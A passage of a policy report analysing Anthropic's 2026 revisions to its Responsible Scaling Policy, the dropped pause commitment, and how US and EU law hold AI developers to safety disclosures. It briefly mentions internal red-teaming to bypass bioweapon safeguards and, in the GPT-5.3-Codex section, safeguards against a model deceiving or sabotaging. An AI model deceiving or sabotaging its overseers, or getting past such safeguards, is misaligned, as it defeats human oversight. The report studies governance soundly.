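Anthropic presented version 3.1, from 2 April, as mostly a clarification. It defined the threshold for automated AI research more clearly and stated that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best. Version 3.0 had also required "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each Risk Report, whereas version 3.1 only requires Anthropic to seek internal feedback. The changelog mentions a change on this subject, but the notes on Anthropic's web page do not.

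Version 3.2, from 29 April, let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, from 26 May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now has to be able to replace a scarce, world-leading specialist, which seems harder to meet than the earlier test of giving "significant" help. But the attack now has to be only comparable to COVID-19 rather than far worse, which makes that part of the threshold easier to meet.

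Among five changes in version 3.4, Anthropic promised to disclose that redactions exist, which outsiders should welcome. It also narrowed its promise to show the complete Risk Reports to staff, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. That is a reasonable concern, but the policy relies partly on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much, and fewer of them can now compare it with the complete one.

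In February Anthropic had also agreed to cover internal models that posed significant extra risks of any kind listed in the policy. By July, this promise covered only the risks of misalignment and automated research, so outsiders would no longer be entitled to an analysis of weapons risks until a model's release. A thief or an employee might use an unreleased model to make a weapon, although Anthropic can argue that a stranger can't.

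The disclosure terms became stronger in some places and weaker in others. Anthropic made the changes fairly easy to trace by including a section in its August *Risk Report* (2026) on changes to the policy since the previous report.

The Roadmap has changed too. In February, Anthropic set itself a January 2027 deadline to build an internal method for bypassing its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons that worked at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, based on a comparison with bounty programmes it ran between April and September, and archived the goal on 19 October. Anthropic both set and judged this test, but the public can at least check the original wording. Anthropic also added a plan to the Roadmap to publish a framework on the pace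 of AI development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Karnofsky's case for flexibility

Holden Karnofsky led the drafting of version 3.0. He had helped to develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he worked at Anthropic. His case for the change comes to roughly this:

1. Nobody can foresee well enough which fixed rules will reduce the risks from future AI.
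2. A rigid rule that turns out to be wrong wastes effort, encourages people to follow its letter only, and distorts their judgement of risk.
3. If one developer restrains itself, the others will not do the same.
4. Anthropic always said that it might revise its policy.
5. So Anthropic was right to replace the promise to pause with achievable goals and candid reports, and was entitled to do so.

The first three premises are about whether the change was wise, and the fourth is about whether Anthropic was free to make it. Someone can therefore accept the first three and still think Anthropic wronged people.

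In 2023 Karnofsky expected tests to show more clearly than they have when a model had become dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a strong case that its models posed little risk of helping people make biological weapons. It then supported a long laboratory trial, but reported in February 2026 that the results were still ambiguous. Karnofsky fears that a company that paused on such evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm.

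This is a good argument against specifying safeguards years ahead, but a less convincing one against the pause itself. Version 2 put the burden on Anthropic to show that the risks were acceptable, and such a rule is meant for cases in which nobody is sure. Anthropic applied ASL-3 in such a case and thinks it was right to do so.

**Distortion.** Karnofsky accepts that firm rules sometimes work. He credits the old policy with getting many departments to cooperate on blocking dangerous biology questions, which probably wouldn't have happened otherwise. He thinks this worked because the target was difficult but achievable. But the higher safety levels seemed to require protecting models from state-backed thieves, and Karnofsky saw no way to do that within two years or so without something like a pause, possibly for years. Staff could gamble on unlikely solutions, or make ordinary improvements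 and hope the rule wouldn't apply soon.

He also felt great pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds, because crossing one could have been disastrous for the company. He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result. Outsiders can't check this account, and he wanted the change. But the account is plausible and doesn't flatter his employer.

Removing the consequences of a bad result does remove a reason to fudge it. A driver has less reason to cheat in an eye test if he keeps his licence either way, but then the test doesn't keep unsafe drivers off the road. Anthropic could instead have kept the rule and let an outsider decide when a model had crossed the line. Karnofsky might reply that no suitable outsider was ready. He says Anthropic had almost no experience with outside review and that reviewers with no ties to the company were hard to find.

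Karnofsky doesn't accept that AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies near the frontier don't want a general slowdown and would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a careful developer that paused would lose influence while the others carried on. He accepts that pausing to raise the alarm might someday be worthwhile, but doesn't want to commit to it in advance.

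Anthropic's history suggests that companies are more likely to follow an example when it is easier to do so. Anthropic noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, says he asks recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes this but objects that Anthropic also encourages rivals to race by racing itself. These examples don't show that others would follow a pause, but they do suggest that others might follow a good Risk Report, so the third premise is much weaker as an objection to firm promises to disclose.

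**The right to revise.** Karnofsky is right that Anthropic had never called its policy permanent. He also argues that the company can't revise it at will, because getting version 3.0 adopted took about a year. That is a fair point about a change as large as version 3.0, but Anthropic then made four smaller revisions in under five months.

As this report uses the terms, Anthropic withdrew its commitment but did not breach it. It announced the change, and nobody has shown that it trained a model in violation of the pause rule before withdrawing it. But it published the new version on the day it took effect, which gave the public no advance notice. Whether a right to revise the policy is a good enough defence depends on what Anthropic had led people to expect.

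### The case that Anthropic broke faith

Anthropic had led people to expect a firm commitment. Its policy opened with the words "a public commitment", while the exception concerning competitors was in a footnote. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, published an essay arguing that responsible scaling policies were "pauses done right". He couldn't commit the company, and the phrase didn't mean that the policy would never change, but by using it he encouraged people who wanted a pause to treat the policy as one. Karnofsky himself accepts that it was easy to believe Anthropic had bound itself to pause even if other developers didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

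In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic broke important promises that people had relied on. Those people could include researchers who joined the company because of the pause, and campaigners who asked less of legislators because one developer seemed to have restrained itself. It's hard to know how many such people there were, or how many had read the footnote. Anthropic's public notice came too late for them to make other plans.

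Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep the promise, and called the admission "absolutely the right thing". He also allowed that a company can have strong reasons to go back on a promise, but held that it must still lose some trust when it does. This position is consistent and seems right. A man who promised to lend his brother money and then lost his job may be wise not to lend it, but he still owes his brother an apology and perhaps some help finding another lender.

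Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a promise is bad. He worries that companies will otherwise be afraid to admit mistakes. His approach is a fair way to judge a plan, but a promise is partly meant to spare other people from reassessing the merits whenever its maker does. If Anthropic wanted outsiders to treat its policy as a draft, it should have said so more prominently.

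Withdrawing a promise also makes a company's next promise less believable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steadfast companies keep 90% of their costly promises and pliable ones keep 30%. An outsider thinks there is a 70% chance that a developer is steadfast, and so a 72% chance that it will keep a costly promise. If the developer then drops one, the outsider should lower the chance that it is steadfast to 25%, and the chance that it will keep its next costly promise to 45%.

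The same withdrawal matters much less for promises that are easy to keep. If steadfast companies keep 98% of these and pliable ones keep 90%, the withdrawal lowers the chance that the developer will keep its next such promise only from about 96% to 92%. Anthropic's change of mind about pausing is therefore weak evidence that it will stop publishing Risk Reports, but strong evidence that it would break any future promise to pause.

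Karnofsky's defenders can object to the first calculation. If the pause promise was harmful, a steadfast company might have dropped it too, so outsiders would learn little about Anthropic's character from the withdrawal. They would still learn that the company sometimes makes promises it later considers harmful.

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed reasons to doubt Anthropic, including version 3.0 and the company's weaker framework for legal compliance, which had no binding terms on its internal use of models. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered by citing actions that had cost the company something, such as delaying its Mythos model, filtering biology questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These actions are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but weaker evidence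 that it will do a particular thing just because it promised to.

### The threshold and the pause of November 2026

The old rule would probably have become awkward for Anthropic within nine months. Under version 2, the company would have needed much stronger safeguards for a model that could dramatically speed up AI development. On 10 November 2026, shortly before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it had met the similar threshold in its current policy. It explained that it judged by "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it didn't think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

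Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out, but together they leave a gap. Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model. Anthropic could therefore avoid the review by arguing that its overall progress has crossed the threshold but no single model has. Its next report, due by February 2027, should show whether it takes that view.

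Karnofsky had predicted that being honest about risk would be easier once an honest answer no longer forced a pause. Anthropic's November statement fits that prediction, but it appeared in a share prospectus, where companies have legal reasons to disclose bad news, and an outside reviewer had just raised the same possibility. So it's hard to tell how much the new policy contributed.

The reviewer was METR, a Californian non-profit that had worked with Karnofsky on the original idea. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had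 done so and whether the review's conclusions depended on the redacted material. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

Anthropic later slowed down anyway. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei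 said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the delay had helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security issues.

Supporters of the new policy can say that Anthropic paused when it saw good reason to, even without a binding rule. Critics can reply that it set the terms to suit itself. Amodei recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic adopted less than a quarter of the shorter figure, though it may lengthen the wait later. It can also resume releases whenever it likes. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Anthropic was willing to do so in November, though its policy did not clearly require it.

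### Can disclosure replace a limit?

A published risk assessment restrains a developer only if someone acts on it. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic could report that its models pose a high risk and continue to develop them. If its case for continuing depended largely on rivals being just as dangerous, its board and the trust would have to approve the report. Anthropic would also have to compare itself with competitors and describe what it had done to warn the public and seek regulation. These duties would make the decision embarrassing, but they would not oblige Anthropic to stop development.

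Anthropic gave slow government action as one reason for the rewrite, so it replaced a limit on itself with information that would be most useful to governments it did not expect to act soon. A later government might act on that information. Employees, customers and investors can act on it too, but they have no say over whether Anthropic trains its next model. In *Dive Into The Details*, his second post on the policy, thezvi called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also cited Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic, while in the lead, didn't follow the rules it recommends to others, that would be a sign that its experiment in governing itself had largely failed.

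A promise to disclose is easier to keep than a promise to pause, because a Risk Report takes staff time, whereas Anthropic could lose its position in the market during a long pause. But competition also affects disclosure. McCandlish's reasons for the redactions were partly about rivals, as were Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pause. Under that pressure, a company is more likely to leave information out of its Risk Reports than to stop publishing them.

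Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the policy forces the reports to be good. He relies on committed staff and on outsiders comparing companies' reports. That might work while Anthropic's staff care about the reports and rivals publish something comparable, but it offers little protection if future management cares less.

### When to be firm

Karnofsky's first three premises support flexibility most strongly when a promise is expensive, depends on other people and concerns a future that nobody understands well. A promise to pause until a model is safe from foreign governments meets all three conditions. A developer that makes such a promise may end up doing harm to keep its word, or looking for excuses to break it.

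Most disclosure promises are different because a company can publish its test results without a rival's cooperation and has a fair idea of the downsides. If the rule turns out slightly wrong, the usual harm is some wasted work. Anthropic had to adjust its Risk Reports in July because very recent events were hard to include at short notice, and a 30-day allowance solved the problem. Publishing dangerous details would be a serious mistake, but a narrow exception can prevent that.

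A developer could therefore accept nearly all of Karnofsky's case against a binding pause and still bind itself to disclose. For example, it could promise to give a reason for every redaction, which Anthropic only aims to do, and to give 60 days' notice before weakening any disclosure term. Anthropic might have found it dangerous to promise never to train a model under certain conditions, but it is hard to see the danger in giving two months' notice that it planned to publish less.

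## When the law holds a company to its public statements

Nobody appears to have sued Anthropic for withdrawing its promise to pause, and such a suit would probably have failed. American law doesn't generally require companies to keep promises made to the public, but it forbids them to deceive customers and investors, and it enforces some promises made to particular people. California and the European Union have begun to require some disclosures that developers used to make by choice, and New York will follow in January 2027.

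### Deceiving customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Only the FTC can enforce this law, so customers can complain to the agency but can't sue under it.

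Suppose a developer says on its sales page that it publishes safety tests for every model, although it skipped the last two. The statement is false, and a reasonable customer would take it literally. The company's best defence would be that hardly any customers read the tests or would have bought something else without them. The FTC usually presumes that express claims are material to customers' decisions, so the company would need evidence to support that defence.

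The FTC's most relevant cases concern privacy policies, which companies also write themselves and revise when they like. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, promised on its website not to share customers' personal information without their consent. It then rented the information to marketers, rewrote the policy to allow this, and applied the new policy to people who had signed up under the old one. In 2004 the FTC charged that breaking the original promise was deceptive and that applying the new policy retroactively was unfair. To settle, Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreed to get customers' consent before applying such a change to information it already had.

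A settlement doesn't bind other courts, but a federal appeals court reached a similar result in *Orkin v. FTC* (1988). Orkin, a pest control company, had promised customers that the annual fee for renewing their termite guarantee would never rise, and then raised it for about 207,000 of them. The court upheld the FTC's finding that this was unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Chatbot users would struggle to show such an injury if a company didn't give them a system card, because they couldn't point to a loss as clear as the extra charges on Orkin customers' bills.

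Gateway and Orkin both got into legal trouble for changing the terms for customers who had already given them data or money. A developer that announces in March that it will stop publishing tests in April is in a much better legal position, at least with customers who pay by the month and can leave. A customer who paid for three years in advance because of the promise would have a stronger complaint.

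For a first deception, the FTC usually obtains an order rather than a fine, but violating the order can be expensive. Facebook accepted one in 2012 after the agency accused it of breaking privacy promises, and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated it. An AI developer under such an order could no longer revise its promise at will.

Under President Trump the FTC has continued to pursue false claims about what AI products can do. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it was 53% accurate in tests. The FTC has been less willing to restrain AI companies where the deception is debatable, and that December it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry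 into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC does not appear to have accused any of them of breaking a transparency promise. But it can demand internal documents, so it could learn things that the researchers who score these companies can't, such as whether a company ran the tests it described.

State attorneys general enforce similar laws. On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts, accusing it of misleading users about ChatGPT's safety. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that they want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, and that Arizona also argues OpenAI has drifted from its original public-interest mission. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) adds that the states call ChatGPT a public nuisance, and that one proposed order would restrict OpenAI from developing self-improving models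 unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had built age-specific protections that many rivals lack. No court has yet ruled on the accusations.

These suits mainly concern what OpenAI told people about a product, so they won't establish a duty to publish test results. But if a company's tests showed a danger while it advertised the product as safe, the tests would be the states' best evidence, so companies have another legal reason to write less down.

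Some states also let private citizens sue. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), an activist challenged Nike's press releases and letters defending the conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court held that the state's advertising laws could apply to them, even though Nike was answering critics rather than describing its shoes. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it without a decision, and Nike settled for $1.5 million. A safety policy is similar to those letters because a company writes it partly to reassure people about how it behaves. But California's voters changed the law in 2004, and private plaintiffs can now sue only if they have lost money or property. Someone who bought a subscription because of a false claim about testing might qualify, but not a worried citizen who never bought one.

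### Deceiving investors

An investor who sues a company for securities fraud must usually show that it knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement of material fact, and that he relied on the statement in buying or selling shares and lost money as a result. If the shares trade on an efficient market, courts presume that he relied on the statement, because the price reflects the company's public statements. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also sue, without proving that anyone relied on the statement.

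Companies often win these cases by arguing that they hadn't stated a fact. Hewlett-Packard had publicised its ethics code after an earlier scandal. In 2010 its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after the company found he had broken the code, partly by submitting inaccurate expense reports. The share price fell, and a union's retirement fund sued. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), a federal appeals court ruled for the company. It held that an ethics code is "inherently aspirational" and tells people how to behave without implying that everyone always does.

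A developer could use the same defence for "we are committed to transparency", because the statement expresses an ideal, and investors can't prove an ideal false. A description of current practice creates a weaker moral obligation than a commitment, but it may give an investor a better case because it was either true or false on the day the company published it.

Courts don't always hold a company to a description of its current practice, as *Singh v. Cigna* (2019) shows. Cigna, a health insurer, told investors that it had "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements". Regulators later found serious failures and barred it from enrolling new customers in some Medicare plans. The court considered the statement too generic for investors to rely on, especially as Cigna had also stressed how complicated the rules were.

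The Cigna court contrasted this with *Meyer v. JinkoSolar* (2014). JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels, had described its pollution-control equipment and 24-hour monitoring teams. Investors said the equipment was already failing to prevent serious pollution. The court in that case let their lawsuit proceed because such detail suggested that the measures worked.

The table applies these cases to some invented sentences. The third column assumes that the investor can prove everything else.

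| What a developer writes | Closest case | Could an investor sue if events contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| "We are committed to openness about safety." | Hewlett-Packard | Probably not |
| "We have policies for testing our models." | Cigna | Probably not, unless it has none |
| "Staff review every flagged biology question within an hour." | JinkoSolar | Yes, if they were not doing so at the time |
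| "We will publish test results for every major model." | None of the three | Yes, if it never meant to; a later change of mind is not enough |

A company's description of its current practices is a weaker moral commitment than a promise, and it gives investors a stronger legal claim only if it is specific. A definite promise can also be fraudulent if the company had already decided to break it when it made the promise, but an investor would need emails or witnesses to prove that.

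Once a company withdraws a promise, later investors can't say they relied on it. Correcting a false description, however, doesn't change the fact that it was false when earlier investors bought their shares. A company can therefore limit its liability by quickly correcting a false statement on its website.

This law may make safety reports less informative. Anthropic's Risk Reports describe particular safeguards in some detail, which helps outside reviewers but exposes Anthropic to legal risk. Lawyers who want to avoid a lawsuit like JinkoSolar's could advise it to write in more general terms, as Cigna did.

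### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that they sold for $83 each and closed that day at $97.17. According to Anthropic (2026), the final offering was 1.127 billion shares, or about $93.5 billion. Anthropic's private investors could already sue for fraud before the listing. The company now has far more shareholders, who can use the presumption of reliance, and must file regular reports with the SEC.

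Buyers of the new shares also have a stronger claim if the registration statement contained a material falsehood. They don't have to prove that Anthropic knew about the falsehood or, in most cases, that they read the registration statement. Any amount they paid above the offering price doesn't count toward damages. If the shares had fallen to $70 by the time of a lawsuit, someone who had paid $97.17 could claim at most $13 a share, the difference between the $83 offering price and $70.

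Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that the company's models may develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also says it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee that it will recognise every capability it ought to restrict. With both warnings, Anthropic prepares investors for safeguards that fall short of its policy's aims.

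One statement in the prospectus comes closer to limiting a promise. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by thezvi, concludes that Anthropic would accept embedded outside evaluators by itself but would slow its development only if the whole industry did. Shareholders who read that statement could hardly complain if Anthropic kept up with its rivals. They might have stronger grounds to complain about its decision, 11 days after the listing, to pause releases on its own. I doubt they would win, since plans can honestly change. But securities law protects investors' money, and too much caution can lose them money just as carelessness can.

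A warning that policies may change would make it harder for investors to sue when Anthropic changes one. It wouldn't protect the company if it told investors that something "may" happen when it already had. In 2023, a federal appeals court let Facebook shareholders sue because the company had presented the misuse of users' data as a possibility, although it allegedly knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused some. The Supreme Court took up the case and then dismissed it without a decision. Anthropic could face the same argument if it told investors that a safeguard might fail when it knew that it already had.

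The listing also makes it easier to challenge how Anthropic's board weighs profit against safety. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its mission of developing AI responsibly. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue to enforce this duty only if together they own at least 2% of the company. For a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At the first day's closing price, $2 million is about 20,600 shares, which many pension funds could easily hold.

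The balancing duty is fairly weak, though. Directors satisfy it if they make an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. A board that carefully discussed a disclosure promise and then dropped it would probably have met the duty. People affected by Anthropic's models have no right to sue over the balance the board strikes unless they also own shares.

More people will soon own Anthropic shares without choosing to. CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO* reports that in October Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, asked the company to postpone its IPO until it had dealt with concerns about safety and governance. His office explained that the city's pension funds would automatically become long-term investors when an index they track adds Anthropic, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security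 concerns*. Teachers and police officers will then have an indirect claim if Anthropic misleads the market. They won't have much influence over its policies, because Anthropic gave its founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters.

### Suing on the promise itself

Courts have rarely treated a company's statements to the general public as contracts, because a contract normally requires an offer that someone accepts and something given in exchange. After the attacks of September 2001, Northwest Airlines gave passengers' records to NASA for security research, although its website said it would not share such information. In *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines* (2004), a federal court dismissed the passengers' contract claim because broad statements of company policy don't generally create contracts. The court added that the passengers hadn't claimed to have read the policy.

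A business customer can avoid relying on a developer's public statements by writing disclosure requirements into its own contract. If a bank's agreement says that the developer will supply test results for every model the bank uses, the developer can't end that duty by editing a web page. But a clause letting the developer change the terms whenever it likes could make the promise illusory, and so unenforceable. The contract also protects only the bank, which may have to keep the results secret.

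Promissory estoppel can help people who gave nothing in return for a promise. A court may enforce the promise if its maker should reasonably have expected someone to rely on it, that person did rely on it, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. Dan Cohen, a political consultant, gave newspapers damaging information about a candidate after reporters promised not to name him. The newspapers named him anyway, and he lost his job. In 1992 Minnesota's Supreme Court used promissory estoppel to uphold his award of $200,000. The promise was definite and made to him personally, and relying on it had clearly harmed him.

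Officials who held off regulating because of a company's public statements would have a weak case for enforcing them. Ypsilanti, a township in Michigan, gave General Motors tax relief after the company said investing in its local plant would allow it to maintain employment there if demand was favourable. General Motors later decided to move the work to Texas. A trial judge ordered it to stay, but an appeals court reversed the order in 1993, holding that the company had expressed the kind of hopes companies always express when seeking tax relief. If a township that had given up tax revenue couldn't enforce such a statement, a legislature that had only postponed a bill probably couldn't either.

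Where a claim of this kind exists, it matters when the company withdrew its promise. Someone who turned down another job or signed a contract before then may have a claim for her losses, but if she acted afterwards, she can't reasonably say she was counting on the promise.

*Musk v. OpenAI* tested founding promises more directly than any other case. Elon Musk, who had given the non-profit about $38 million, sued in 2024, arguing that its leaders had abandoned their promise to develop AI openly and for the public's benefit. His first complaint relied on a "founding agreement" pieced together from emails and OpenAI's early documents. He dropped that suit and filed another in federal court, where his main claim became that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. In March 2025 the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case proceeded. She considered it a toss-up whether the emails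 had created an enforceable trust.

The trial did not settle that question, because in May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. OpenAI therefore won without a ruling that its founding statements were mere aspirations. The result is still discouraging for anyone who wants to enforce a promise of openness. A company may drift away from such a promise over several years, and people who wait until they are sure it has been broken can run out of time. Musk also had money at stake and private emails with the founders, which a researcher who had read only the public announcement in 2015 would have lacked.

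### California's law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets a public authority enforce some safety disclosures even if nobody has bought or lost anything. Most of the law applies to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year.

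Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework covering, for example, how it tests for catastrophic risks, protects model weights and uses outside evaluators. By the day it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes summaries of its risk assessments. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how it manages them, but statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and penalties are up to $1 million per violation.

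These duties would have changed some of the disputes of 2025. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after the release, which would now be too late. But the law doesn't count access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model as a release, so Google might still have argued that its "experimental" version was exempt. That would have been hard to argue when everyone with the free app had access. OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model would now depend largely on computing power, which is a much clearer test, though OpenAI keeps the figure secret.

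A company still decides what its framework contains. It could replace a strict testing threshold with a loose one and still comply, as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. In principle, it could change the rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and tell the public four weeks later. An investigator would have to check internal records to find out which rule applied on Tuesday. The attorney general could argue that the old text was misleading while it remained on the website, but the law would be clearer if changes took effect only on publication.

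A company can also keep its most ambitious promises out of the legal document. In February 2026 Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI systems". Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate framework, which Nathan Calvin criticised as weaker. OpenAI also wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. If Anthropic skipped a Risk Report that only the voluntary policy requires, it might not violate the duty to follow its legal framework. But if it falsely claimed to have followed the voluntary policy, the ban on misleading statements could apply. So under SB 53 too, it may be easier to punish a company for misdescribing what it did than for breaking a promise.

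### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53's duty to follow a framework came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as having High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had noticed Anthropic's deleted web page, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. It argued that the framework requires safeguards against misalignment, such as deception or sabotage by the model, at that capability level, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

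OpenAI said the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal independently for a long time. It told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. It said its proxy tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it.

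OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that can't act for long by itself has fewer opportunities to sabotage anything. But the company wrote the sentence, decided what it meant after a dispute became likely, and judged whether the model met the condition. Courts often read an unclear contract against whoever drafted it. SB 53 doesn't say whether courts should treat frameworks the same way. If they did, companies would have a reason to write more clearly, though companies might do so by promising less.

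California's attorney general does not appear to have announced any finding or penalty in the case, so it remains unclear whether the release broke the law. Before 2026, critics in this position could only write an open letter, as the British parliamentarians did about Google. Now they can also ask an official to investigate, but the official doesn't have to tell them the outcome.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

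New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its first version would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version largely follows California's law in requiring large developers to publish a framework and keep to it. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will publish annual reports, so the public may learn more about compliance in New York than it has in California.

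Illinois legislators took a similar approach in SB 315 and added an independent audit of whether a developer follows its framework. The audit addresses the weakness the Codex complaint exposed, since an auditor can look at tests and records that a watchdog never sees. But the auditor would still have to apply the developer's own rules, including any it had recently loosened.

The EU's AI Act gives a company less freedom over the substance of its commitments. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks, regardless of their own policies. A signatory of the Code of Practice may revise its framework, but it must record the change and its reasons, and the AI Office can find the new version inadequate. A company that left the Code would still have to comply with the Act and convince the AI Office that its own method was good enough.

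| Law | Disclosures it makes compulsory | What the company may still rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework; report with each new frontier model; reasons for material changes | Thresholds, tests and safeguards, with publication up to 30 days later |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports to the state | Much the same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, with an outside audit | The rules that the auditor applies |
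| EU AI Act and Code | Public summary of training data; fuller documents for officials and business customers | Methods and thresholds, if they still meet the Act's duties |

None of these laws requires a developer to publish its system prompts, model weights or research papers. xAI's promise about Grok's prompts and Meta's statements about open models therefore remain voluntary, though the general rules against deception still apply to them.

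The possible fines also differ greatly. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to WGCU, or $1 million roughly every 16 minutes. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue for the year to September at $35 billion, and 3% of that would be just over $1 billion. A large developer could treat a Californian fine as a minor expense but would have to take a European one seriously. However, developers send most of what the EU requires to officials, so the public may have to rely on the weaker American laws for documents it can read.

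## Ways to make a disclosure promise harder to withdraw

The law still leaves developers much discretion over what they disclose. A developer that wants people to believe its promises can give up some of its freedom to drop them, usually by giving an outsider a role. Arrangements differ in who can release the company from its promise, how much notice outsiders get, who would detect a lapse, and what the company would lose by withdrawing.

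In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of colleagues argued that published principles weren't enough to earn trust and that developers should make claims outsiders could check. Their ten proposals included outside audits, rewards for people who find safety flaws, shared records of incidents and better ways to measure how much computing power a project used. Several developers now pay such rewards, and outside evaluators review some of their reports. Measurement of computing power seems to have advanced much less. In January 2026 Brundage launched AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits of frontier developers.

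Most of the 2020 proposals help outsiders find out whether a company is keeping its promise, but they do little to stop the company from openly withdrawing it. The table therefore covers detecting a broken promise and withdrawing a promise separately.

| Arrangement | Who can release the company | Notice to outsiders | Who would detect a lapse | What withdrawal costs |
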